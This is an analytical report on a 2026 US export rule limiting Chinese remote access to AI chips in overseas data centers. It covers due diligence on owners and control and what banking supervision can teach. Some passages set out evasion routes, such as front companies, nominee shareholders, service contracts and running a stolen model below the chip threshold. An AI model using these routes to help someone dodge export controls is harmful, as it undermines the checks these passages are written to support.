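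The wording fits a company that owns its building and its chips, but is harder to apply to the invented chain, where the Singapore company owns the chips, the landlord runs the building and the neocloud runs the computers. The neocloud is the most natural "operator", since it decides who gets to use the machines. But if the reseller knew about the front company and the neocloud did not, BIS might argue that the reseller made the transfer.

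An officer who checks customers only when they sign up would miss later changes in their orders or ownership. If the reseller began with 600 chips for a Chinese customer and later ordered another 200 for it, the second order would take the total past the threshold. The same could happen without a new order if a Chinese company bought a Singaporean start-up that was already renting 800 chips. The start-up would have a new ultimate parent, though its account, staff and software might all stay the same.

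### The exemption for recommender systems

Some Chinese companies can pass the threshold without a license because they use the chips for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts. BIS does not think these systems pose the same threat to national security.

Suppose a Chinese online shop rents 1,000 H100s and uses 900 for its recommender system and 100 for a chatbot. If BIS does not count the 900 exempt chips, the other 100 total about 1.6 million TPP, well under the threshold. If the shop then moves 700 chips from recommendations to training a language model, it has 800 chips in non-exempt uses, and the neocloud needs a license.

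The neocloud would probably not notice this on bare-metal servers. It can ask the shop to run its recommender system on separate servers and to report any change, but it has to rely on the shop's word for what those servers do. Large Chinese internet companies often both run recommender systems and develop language models, so a customer's line of business does not show which of the two it is using the servers for.

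### The 90 days and the five countries

Data center operators that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS reviews applications case by case. A pending application is not enough, so a slow decision could force an operator to cut off the customer or "face future export restrictions". A company that signed its first large Chinese customer on November 20 does not get the 90 days.

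The separate license requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil does not depend on the 12 million threshold. A single eight-chip server for a Malaysian hospital may need a license even if no Chinese company uses it. Shipments already on their way could go ahead for about another month under certain conditions.

Buyers with an American parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if exporters file reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. The exemption covers only that requirement, so section 744.24 still applies if an American-owned data center in Malaysia rents 800 H100s to a Chinese developer. Section 744.24 also applies in countries outside the five, such as Japan, where Tencent rented Blackwell chips through Datasection.

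The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries to the five. BIS has warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but the warning gives it a reason to help American investigators even when Singaporean law does not require it to.

### Why a stolen model can run below the threshold

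A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in eight bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 640. Two servers have 1,280, which is enough to hold the model with some memory left over for the requests it is processing. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the model needs four servers.

Two servers have a combined TPP of about 253,000, or 2 percent of the 12 million threshold, and four have about 4 percent. Someone who had stolen a model that runs on two servers could run 47 copies of it on 752 chips and stay below the threshold.

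The output of those copies depends on how efficiently they run. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or two trillion in this case. If each of the 16 chips in two servers achieved 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 5 percent of its top eight-bit speed, one copy would produce about 800 tokens a second, or 69 million a day. That is plenty for a small group that wants help with hacking or weapons research. A service with a million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would need about 145 copies on 2,320 chips, about three times the threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they would need less computing per token.

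The rule limits training models and serving them to large numbers of people, but it does little to stop someone from using a model they already have, even though BIS presents it as a limit on computing power for "training or running" advanced models. It also abolishes the export classification for AI model weights that the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule had created. Investigators looking for a stolen model would have to find it among thousands of ordinary small rentals, which section 744.24 gives the provider no reason to examine closely.

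### Which firms must look, and which are liable only if they know

BIS tells data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform due diligence, but it does not name resellers or brokers. The license requirement itself depends on what a company knows. BIS may therefore expect some companies in the chain to investigate their customers, while others may mostly be able to wait until they learn something they cannot ignore.

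| Party | Does BIS tell it to look? | When it could be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Server seller | Yes, as an exporter | If it knew at the time of sale that the chips were meant for large-scale restricted use |
| Singapore company (owner) | Unclear, because it owns chips but runs no data center | If it knew of the developer and let the use continue without a license |
| Landlord | Perhaps, if "data center" includes the company that runs the building | If it knew and counted as a party to the transfer |
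| Neocloud | Yes, as the operator | If it knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that a restricted company was using the chips |
| Reseller | Not by name | If it knew and made the transfer or helped someone else break the rule |
| Front company | Not by name | It knows who the developer is, so its liability depends on its part in the transfer |

The neocloud has the heaviest burden. It has to check who is getting access, but its direct customer is a reseller with no Chinese parent, so checking only that customer would find nothing wrong. Because the rule refers to "indirect access", the neocloud has a reason to ask for the names of the reseller's customers, but the rule gives it no right to an answer. If the reseller refuses, the neocloud has to decide whether the refusal is ordinary commercial secrecy or a warning sign.

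Rules that require a list of remote users are easier to check because officials can compare the list with other records. Under the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China, published in the Federal Register, a license application must list certain remote users and show that the recipient has "rigorous" customer checks. But under section 744.24, a neocloud that decides it does not need a license sends BIS no application, so BIS may never learn that the reseller exists.

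### The dispute over earlier rentals

In the rule, BIS comments on whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster considers these statements contestable. They matter most to companies like Indosat and Datasection, which supplied Chinese users when the industry generally believed that doing so was legal.

These companies can point to the 2009 opinion and to BIS's May 2026 guidance, which let genuine data center operators keep using chips they already had. Wiley agrees that US export controls did not bar data centers from selling remote access before November. BIS also describes the new control as a "logical extension of existing controls", so the companies can argue that the earlier controls presumably did not cover all remote access.

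BIS's best reply depends on who the chips were bought for. The law firm note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the older license requirement already covered advanced chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent, and that BIS never suspended it. A data center has a strong defense if it bought general-purpose capacity and later found a Chinese customer, but a weaker one if it ordered particular machines with a Chinese customer's money, as Megaspeed may have done for Apex. An investigator should therefore find out whether the rental contract or the chip order came first.

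### Cost, procedure and enforcement

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". The industry has reason to worry about the cost. By early December, the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Supporters could reply that the rule was meant to stop some of this business. The total does not show how much of the business involved Chinese customers or how much will resume once companies have licenses.

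SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and keep running finished models on chips abroad. The threshold would encourage this, because training a large model usually requires many closely connected chips, while copies of a finished model can run separately at small sites. The rule would then make training harder for Chinese companies, but their overseas rentals would become smaller, more scattered and harder for officials to trace.

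How the government wrote the rule has also drawn criticism. Commerce issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule is still binding, but BIS's staff will have to explain the terms "aggregate" and "linked", which they may not have chosen.

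A more serious doubt is whether BIS can enforce the rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries, and raises the question of whether better enforcement of the existing controls would have done more than new licenses. Commenting on BIS's earlier guidance, an expert quoted by Asia Times said that foreign governments have no obligation to help Washington trace a company's owners.

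BIS can put pressure on a data center in Malaysia without winning a court case there, because a neocloud needs new chips every few years and BIS can stop it from getting them. This gives the neocloud and the Singapore company a strong incentive to comply, since both have expensive equipment to replace. The incentive is much weaker for the reseller, which can rent from someone else, and weaker still for the front company, which owns no chips and can close once the developer has finished its training run.

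## Checking who owns and controls the customer

Suppose the reseller in the invented chain agrees to name its customer. The neocloud's compliance officer now has a Singapore company to vet, but does not know that it is a front for a Chinese developer. In its November rule, BIS expects data centers to find out whether anyone in China or another listed place owns or controls their customers. The officer can borrow methods from banks and sanctions lawyers, but these methods differ in how they measure ownership and control.

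### Vetting the front company

The officer first gets the company's record from the Singapore register, because a copy from the customer could be altered. The record gives the company's address, directors, shareholders and date of formation. A six-week-old company that wants 800 chips should be able to explain the order. The officer should also check the company's address, as well as its name, against the US Entity List. According to BIS's Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register (2025), BIS lists some addresses because many diverted goods have passed through companies there, such as corporate secretaries and logistics firms.

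The officer should next check each director's identity, look up their other directorships and speak to the one who will sign the contract. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, and foreign founders often hire a professional for the role. A director who sits on 60 boards and cannot say what the chips are for probably does not run the company.

To find the owners, the officer asks for the company's list of shareholders, then for the shareholder list of each company named on it, and continues until only people are left. This may still not reveal the owners, because firms that set up companies also supply nominee shareholders, who hold shares for someone else, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman explain in *Global Shell Games*. The officer should therefore ask for a signed statement of whether anyone holds shares on another person's behalf. The officer should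 also check any agreement between the shareholders, since it may give one of them more votes than its shares suggest.

The officer may learn more about the end user by asking how the customer funds the rental than by asking who owns its shares. The 800 chips cost roughly $14 million a year to rent. If the front company had revenue of $900,000 last year, the rental would cost more than 15 times its revenue, so an investor, a lender or a client must be paying. All three are common in honest business, and each should have a contract that the officer can ask to see. In the invented chain, the money comes from the developer.

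Finally, the officer compares the order with the company's history. Accounts, staff numbers and old cloud bills would show whether it has ever used computing on this scale. The officer can also check whether the chips suit the company's stated business. If the company says it is a film studio, the officer might ask why it wants H100s, which lack the circuits that other Nvidia chips use to render realistic light.

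Many genuine AI start-ups would look suspicious under these checks because they are new, have no revenue and spend an investor's money on chips. A start-up can usually resolve a false alarm by introducing its investor to the officer.

### Ownership, control and headquarters

Once the officer has the documents, they can use any of three tests to decide whether the company counts as Chinese. An ownership test adds up the shares held by Chinese owners. A control test identifies who can make the company's decisions, regardless of shares. A headquarters test is based on where the ultimate parent has its head office.

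Suppose the front company's Singaporean director owns 40 percent of it and a Singapore holding company owns 60 percent. The developer's Chinese parent owns 45 percent of the holding company, and a Singaporean investor owns the other 55 percent. The Chinese parent then indirectly owns 27 percent of the front company (0.6 × 0.45). A US bank would have to name any person who owns 25 percent or more of the front company, but someone would need to own about 93 percent of the Chinese parent to reach that level through this chain, so the bank might never name anyone in China.

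The US Treasury's sanctions rules and BIS's Affiliates Rule both use a 50 percent threshold. They apply it separately at each level of ownership instead of multiplying the stakes together, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* explains. If the Chinese parent is on the Entity List but owns less than half of the holding company, the holding company is unrestricted, and its 60 percent stake does not count towards restricting the front company. If the parent bought another 5 percent of the holding company, bringing its stake to 50 percent, both companies would become restricted, even though the parent's multiplied share of the front company would be only 30 percent.

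In an example from BIS, two listed companies, A and B, own 35 percent and 15 percent of Company C. Together they own 50 percent, so C is restricted. C owns half of Company D, so D is restricted too, even though A and B's combined indirect stake in D is only 25 percent.

The control test can give a different answer with the same shares. If the shareholders' agreement lets the Chinese parent choose three of the front company's five directors, the parent controls the company even though it owns only 27 percent. The headquarters test is harder to apply. Most of the shares trace back to the Singaporean investor, which suggests that the ultimate parent is in Singapore, but BIS could argue that the real parent is the company that chooses most of the board. A cautious officer would treat the front company as Chinese or ask BIS.

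The table applies the tests to the front company under four possible sets of owners. The ownership column assumes that the Affiliates Rule is in force.

| Who owns the front company | Restricted by the 50 percent ownership test? | Who controls it? | Where is its ultimate parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese parent, not on the Entity List, has 60 percent; director has 40 | No, because the parent is not listed | Chinese parent | China |
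| Chinese parent has 45 percent of a holding company that has 60, and chooses most directors | No, even if the parent is listed | Chinese parent | Probably Singapore |
| Two Chinese companies on the Entity List have 35 and 15 percent; Singaporean founder has 50 and runs it | Yes | Founder | Probably Singapore |
| Singaporean director has 100 percent and a service contract with the developer | No | Director, unless the contract gives the developer power over the company | Singapore |

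A company can combine the tests in its own policy. About a month before the Affiliates Rule, Anthropic decided to cut ties with companies more than 50 percent owned by a parent in China, according to Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*. That policy would exclude only the first company in the table.

For AI chips, US law looks mainly at where a company is headquartered. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), a note on BIS's May guidance, advises exporters and resellers to check the corporate structure and headquarters of end users as well as customers. An officer who searches only the Entity List would miss most Chinese companies, because they are not on it.

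### The suspended Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions covered a listed company and its branches but not its subsidiaries, which are legally separate. BIS had to add each subsidiary by name, and the listed company could set up another one. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies.

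The rule made a seller liable for an unlicensed export even if it did not know who owned the buyer. This is stricter than the November 2026 rule on remote access, which depends on what a supplier knows. A seller that knew a listed company owned part of the buyer, but not how much, had to find out, obtain a license or identify an exception before going ahead. BIS also treated a large minority stake, or directors shared with a listed company, as a warning sign that called for more checks.

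The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). Just before the year ended, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*). China extended its own suspension of several trade measures by two months, including export controls on 16 American organizations (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs*). Whether the rule returns therefore depends on trade talks as well as on BIS's view of the risk, but it will return in January 2027 if BIS does nothing.

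While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS has to name subsidiaries again. In November it moved to list Speedmatrix separately from its owner, Megaspeed. The rule would have made that unnecessary if Megaspeed owned at least half of Speedmatrix. But the rule applies to foreign companies, so it apparently would not have covered Aivres, the American subsidiary of the listed server maker Inspur. Treasury's 50 percent rule is still in force for sanctions, so officers still have to check ownership.

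The two sides arguing over the rule's burden were partly counting different things. In its Federal Register notice (2025), BIS estimated that a one-year suspension would save 245 license applications. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce official, told Axios that companies would have to investigate buyers even if they did no business with China. Most of those investigations would find that no license was needed, so they would not appear in BIS's count. Kendler doubted whether small and medium-sized companies could cope, and many neoclouds and resellers are small.

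### Thousands of requests for an untraceable company

All these tests assume that someone has recorded the owners correctly. Findley, Nielson and Sharman checked this assumption in 2010 and 2011 by posing as customers of corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for others. An international standard requires governments to be able to find a company's real owners, and the researchers argued that in practice they can do this only if these firms collect proof of identity.

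The researchers found 3,773 firms through Google searches and, posing as 21 invented consultants, sent them 7,466 requests covering 182 countries. Each consultant said they wanted to set up a company for tax, liability and confidentiality reasons and asked what identity documents the firm needed. The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email, so any difference in the replies too large to be chance came from the wording.

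In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a country such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he lived in a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the international rules, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

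The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. One American firm wrote that it needed only the name of the new company.

The table shows results for the international sample, which included a few American firms. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

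| Version of the email | Received a reply | Offered a company with no ID | Asked for certified ID | Asked for certified ID, among replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 55% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 34% |
| Corruption | 46% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Terrorism | 42% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 37% |
| Warning of penalties | 50% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 32% |
| Extra payment | 50% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 28% |

Findley and colleagues concluded that firms asked the corruption-risk customer for certified documents less often than the low-risk one. Most of the difference came from firms that did not reply. Among those that did, the shares were nearly the same, at 33 percent for the corruption-risk customer and 34 percent for the low-risk one. This is still a poor result, because the rules call for more scrutiny of riskier customers. Offering extra money had a clearer effect, reducing the share among replies to 28 percent.

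To check whether silence was a polite way of turning down a suspicious customer, the researchers sent a harmless question to the firms that had never answered, asking whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk.

The biggest surprise was that untraceable companies were easiest to get in rich countries. A customer had to approach an average of 7.8 firms there before one offered a company without any ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas had some of the best compliance records. In a separate sample of American firms, about 41 percent of those that replied required no documents, and only 10 of 1,722 met the international standard.

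The researchers attribute the difference to regulation. Several countries that licensed and inspected these firms had almost perfect records, while the United States did not license them. Poor countries also did better than rich ones, which suggests that cost was not the main obstacle. The neocloud's officer therefore can't rely on a company's place of registration to judge how much anyone has checked the company. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to verify foreign customers more thoroughly than American ones, although American companies were among the easiest to get anonymously.

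The experiment measured only emails, and the researchers never bought a company. Some firms may have asked for a passport later, and others may have asked for one and then accepted a poor copy. The results could therefore understate or overstate how strictly firms check identity.

### Later tests of company sellers and banks

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules on company ownership. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of requests that led to an offer without ID rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The second experiment used a different list of firms, so the decline may not be real, but there is no sign of the improvement the new rules were supposed to bring.

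The same paper compared compliance in the first experiment with a score for the strength of each country's laws in 2010. Compliance was higher on average in countries with stronger laws, but the score accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation. Compliance in the United States was much lower than its score would predict.

Banks have more experience with these checks and more to lose. In a related experiment, the researchers set up 12 real shell companies and asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Some of the companies came from places with a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing, and others from Australia or New Zealand.

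The banks hardly distinguished between the customers. One claiming revenue of $30 million got much the same treatment as one claiming $500,000. A terrorism risk led to more refusals and fewer replies, but banks tended to accept or reject risky customers outright instead of investigating them further. In about a third of their requests for documents, the banks did not specify that the papers had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's passport would have been enough.

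*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests in its summary that banks follow routines instead of weighing risk against reward. If so, telling a neocloud's staff to "use judgment" may achieve little, and a fixed rule would fit their routine better. For instance, the neocloud could require a second person to review every order that costs more than the customer's revenue last year. That person would then review the front company's order even if nobody found it suspicious.

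### What ownership registers can add

Governments have tried to make the officer's job easier by requiring companies to declare their beneficial owners to a central register. The 2022 paper points out that Britain did not require proof of these declarations. Its register listed one owner as Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another as XXXXXX. In November 2025, Britain began requiring directors and major owners to verify their identity. This should remove invented names, but a real person can still prove their identity and falsely claim to own a company.

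Access to ownership registers has also become harder in the European Union. In November 2022, the EU's highest court struck down the general public's right to see them, because public access interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including some who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid money laundering. An officer checking compliance with American export rules might have trouble qualifying.

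A 2021 US law required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, a Treasury bureau. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. If the front company were formed in Delaware, it would not have to report its owners. Even if it had reported them, the neocloud could not have searched the reports, because FinCEN shared them only with government agencies and, with the customer's consent, banks.

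Singapore also collects the names of the people who control its companies but shows them only to the authorities. The neocloud can buy a list of the front company's registered shareholders but has to ask the company about anyone behind them. An official investigating the same company could get the government's record and compare it with what the company told the neocloud.

### When the owner tells the truth

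Ownership checks can miss a developer who is connected to a front company by a service contract, because shareholder lists don't include such contracts. Suppose the officer does everything right and finds that the front company is the last one in the table of owners. The company is real, and its director has a genuine passport and owns every share, holding none for anyone else. The company passes all three tests, and a perfect register would show the same owner.

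This differs from using a nominee shareholder, who lies about the shares' real owner. Here the director has not lied about ownership, so further ownership checks would not uncover a false answer. The officer has to ask who will use the chips and who is paying for them.

The director may lie about that, but a written answer is still worth getting, because Singapore can prosecute a false statement and the neocloud would have proof that it asked.

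The officer's best remaining clue is that the rental costs far more than the company earns. That clue would disappear if the developer worked through an established Singapore software firm with revenue of $200 million, because the order would fit the firm's size, history and bank balance. The firm could even be using some of the 800 chips for its own products, and the officer could not tell from its papers how many of the others, if any, the developer was using.

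## Supervising a customer's customers: the experience of banks

The neocloud's compliance officer could question the front company only because the reseller had agreed to name it. If a reseller refuses, the neocloud is serving a company it has never heard of. Banks have long been in this position when they move money for other banks' customers. Those customers have no contract with the bank moving the money, and regulators have had to decide how much it must find out about them.

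### How one bank serves another bank's customers

Suppose a café in Tallinn owes Ana's bakery in Ohio $5,000 for a baking course. The café's Estonian bank has no American branch, so it keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York. It takes the money from the café and instructs the New York bank to pay Ana's bank out of that account. This is called correspondent banking, and the New York bank is the correspondent and the Estonian bank the respondent. Large international banks act as correspondents for thousands of others, according to *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering.

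The chain can be longer. A small bank in Georgia with no account in New York might send its customers' dollars through the Estonian bank's account, which bankers call nesting. Two banks then stand between the New York bank and the person paying.

Some respondents also let their customers use the New York account directly, for example by writing checks on it. Under this arrangement, called a payable-through account, the New York bank receives instructions from people it has never vetted.

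In the invented chain, the neocloud is in the New York bank's position and the reseller is in the Estonian bank's.

### Vetting the intermediary

Under FATF's Recommendation 13, the New York bank has to vet the Estonian bank but does not have to vet the café. It has to identify the Estonian bank's owners, learn what kinds of customers will use the account and how much money to expect, and find out whether any authority has investigated the Estonian bank for money laundering. It also has to assess the Estonian bank's controls. For a riskier bank, FATF suggests reading the independent audit of those controls, interviewing the compliance staff and perhaps visiting. A senior manager at the New York bank must approve the relationship.

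The New York bank must refuse to deal with a shell bank, which is one that has no real presence in the country that licensed it and belongs to no supervised group. A local agent or a few junior employees do not count as a presence. If the Estonian bank serves other banks through the account, it has to disclose them, and the New York bank needs a way to detect any it leaves out.

Once the account is open, the New York bank monitors the payments. If one looks odd, it can ask the Estonian bank how long it has had the customer behind the payment, who owns that customer and where the money came from. FATF says the New York bank can ask about particular payments without having to check every customer of the Estonian bank. It clarified this because confusion about "know your customer's customer" was one reason banks were closing accounts.

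FATF is stricter about payable-through accounts because the user has direct access to the account. The New York bank must be able to identify the ultimate user, and the Estonian bank must hand over its file on that user when asked. A bare-metal rental is closer to this arrangement than to ordinary correspondent banking, because the developer's engineers log in to the neocloud's servers themselves.

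### Relying on someone else's check

Recommendation 17 covers financial firms that want to rely on a customer check another firm has already done. If Ana opened an investment account, the broker could accept her bank's check of her identity in countries that allow this. The broker would have to be able to get a copy of the bank's information without delay, and be satisfied that the bank is regulated and has reliable procedures. The broker would still be responsible if the check turned out to be poor.

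The AWS template contract made the reseller solely responsible for reselling lawfully. A broker, by contrast, could not escape its duty to the regulator by putting such a clause in its contract with Ana's bank.

The requirement that the other firm be regulated would also exclude most compute resellers, because no agency licenses them or inspects their customer files.

### Making the name travel with the payment

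When the café pays Ana, Recommendation 16 requires the café's bank to put information about both of them in the payment message, and the banks in between to pass it on. The New York bank can then compare the café's name with a sanctions list without having met the café's owner.

In June 2025, FATF (2025) revised the recommendation to clarify who must include the information and keep it unchanged. Under the revision, the payment chain starts with the institution that receives the customer's instruction. For cross-border payments between individuals above $1,000 or €1,000, the standard information will be name, address and date of birth. Card payments for goods and services remain exempt from most of these requirements. The changes take effect by the end of 2030, and FATF (2026) was still consulting on guidance in June 2026.

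The United States has moved more slowly. American banks must pass on names with transfers of $3,000 or more. In 2020, FinCEN proposed lowering the threshold to $250 for cross-border transfers, but it has now withdrawn the plan, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

A bank can also leave a customer's name out of a payment message. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, partly because it had done this for sanctioned clients. Investigators could compare the messages with the bank's own customer records, which showed who the clients were.

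A payment message can be complete and still name the wrong person. If the florist who uses Ana's account pays a foreign supplier, the message will carry the bakery's name.

### Cutting off an institution

Under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the Treasury can act against a foreign bank that it has "reasonable grounds" to consider a primary money laundering concern. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the evidence may include secret information. The Treasury can choose from five special measures. Four require American banks to keep or report more information, and the fifth restricts or forbids correspondent accounts for the foreign bank. The Treasury must first consult other departments and consider how much legitimate business the foreign bank does.

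FinCEN used the fifth measure against Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate that laundered money for North Korean hackers and online scammers. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025) explains that the parent did not appear to be registered as a business anywhere. Its companies shared cryptocurrency infrastructure, so outsiders had trouble telling which one had carried out a transaction. One had recently changed its name from Huione Guarantee to Haowang Guarantee. FinCEN treated the group as a single institution, which avoided the need to pursue each company separately.

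Haowang ran a marketplace that the analysis firm Chainalysis estimates handled at least $49 billion in cryptocurrency from 2021 onward. It defended itself as a compute reseller typically would, by describing itself as a platform that "does not participate in nor understand the specific business of the customer". This did not protect it, because section 311 depends on what an institution is used for as well as what it knows.

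American banks also had to take steps to stop Huione from using their other foreign correspondents' accounts. Otherwise, after losing its own accounts, Huione could have returned as a nested customer of another bank. BIS's Entity List can similarly cut a reseller off from new chips, but the reseller can rent chips instead of owning them. A compute version of section 311 would have to require every neocloud to look for the banned reseller among its customers' customers.

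FinCEN proposed the measure on May 5, 2025, and it took effect 196 days later, on November 17. Huione had also issued its own digital currency, which it claimed nobody could freeze, so it had an alternative to the banks.

### What Danske Bank told its American banks

Between 2008 and 2016, the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, served wealthy customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them in Russia. It attracted them by letting them move large sums with little oversight, and some of its employees helped them hide behind shell companies. The branch moved $160 billion for these customers through banks in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*.

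The American banks had asked about the branch's controls, its customers and its monitoring of payments, which is roughly what Recommendation 13 requires. Danske knew that they would not open or keep the accounts without answers, and it lied to them. By February 2014 at the latest, it knew from internal audits, regulators and a whistleblower that some of the branch's customers were making highly suspicious payments. It continued to mislead the American banks, and its false answers persuaded one of them to open a new account.

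The case shows that a questionnaire is weak evidence when the respondent earns money from the customers it is asked about. Reading the respondent's internal audits seems a better method. An American bank that had insisted on this, as FATF recommends for risky relationships, might have learned in 2014 what the questionnaire did not reveal. Danske could have withheld or altered the audits too, but more people would have had to take part in the deception.

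Danske pleaded guilty in December 2022 and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, about 1.3 percent of the money it moved. The fees it earned are a fairer comparison, and they were also only a small share of that money. The punishment came more than six years after the business ended. A training run lasts weeks or months, so a penalty this late would come after the run had finished, though it can still deter other resellers.

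Some authorities punish a false answer as a separate offense. In July 2026, New York's financial regulator announced that Swedbank, a Swedish bank with subsidiaries in the Baltic states, would pay $50 million for withholding information from it. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the penalty was for a lack of candor, not for money laundering. A regulator can use this power quickly because it has to prove only that the bank had the information and did not provide it. A neocloud has no similar power over a reseller and would have to sue for breach of contract.

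### When the bank at the top does not look

While the American banks that Danske deceived had at least questioned it, Bank of America, the country's second-largest bank, admitted in October 2026 that it had willfully broken the main US anti-money-laundering law. Among other failures, it had not carried out the required checks on correspondent accounts for foreign banks, and it had reported more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions late, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). Its penalty for these failures was $1.2 billion, of which $750 million goes to the federal bank regulator (Wiseman and Amiri, *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine*, 2026).

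Monitoring can fail in the same way. UBS Financial Services, an American broker, paid a $125 million penalty in August 2026. According to the law firm Troutman, it had not monitored more than 50,000 foreign currency transfers worth over $10 billion. FinCEN had pointed out the gap in 2018, but the company had not fixed it.

Both companies had compliance departments, government examiners and decades of practice. A neocloud founded three years ago is unlikely to do better just because a rule requires it to monitor its resellers. FinCEN found these failures because it could inspect the records and return later, so a monitoring duty on neoclouds would also need an inspector.

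### Synapse and the customers nobody could match to their money

Synapse Financial Technologies was a middleman between banks and financial apps. An app such as Yotta signed up savers, one of Synapse's partner banks held their money, and Synapse kept the ledger of who owned what. According to the June status report by the bankruptcy trustee's firm (Cravath, 2024), most of the money sat in pooled accounts that each bank held "for benefit of" the savers. Each bank could see the total in its pool but relied on Synapse for the savers' names and balances.

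Synapse went bankrupt in April 2024 and dismissed its last employees on May 24. Its four partner banks still had the money but could not tell whose it was. About 85,000 Yotta customers reported being locked out of their accounts, according to Banking Dive. The trustee first reported that the banks held roughly $180 million for end users. Her July report put the pooled accounts alone at $219 million, according to Cravath, so even the total took weeks to establish.

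Synapse's ledger showed that savers were owed more than the banks held. The trustee put the gap at $65 million to $96 million, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*. If the ledger was right, the banks should have held $284 million to $315 million, and between 23 and 30 percent of that was missing. If it was wrong, some of the missing money may never have existed. By December 2024, the banks had returned over $191 million, or 87 percent of what they held, according to Cravath. PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* reports that the trustee did not have the money or staff to find out what had happened to the rest.

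This can happen even if nobody lied about a customer's identity and the apps checked every saver's passport. The records failed because only one company could connect the savers to the money, and the banks did not keep a working copy of its ledger. In September 2024, the US agency that insures bank deposits proposed that banks holding such pools keep accurate records of each owner and compare them with the balance daily.

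The neocloud can learn more from this than from any identity check. It knows that the reseller has 100 servers, and it could require a dated list of which customer has which ones. If the list covers only 90, the neocloud can ask about the other ten. Servers are harder to match to customers than money is, because a reseller can lawfully rent one server to two customers at different hours. The list also would not expose the developer, since it would name the front company instead. But if the reseller went out of business, an official would still have the list and would know which customers to ask.

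### Banks that stopped serving whole countries

Supervising another bank is expensive, and a mistake can cost a billion dollars, so many banks have concluded it is easier to close the account. FATF calls it de-risking when a bank drops an entire country or class of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, and the number of country pairs with a direct banking link fell by about 10 percent. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on dirty money, which suggests that the rules had some of their intended effect, although honest exporters in those countries also lost their banks.

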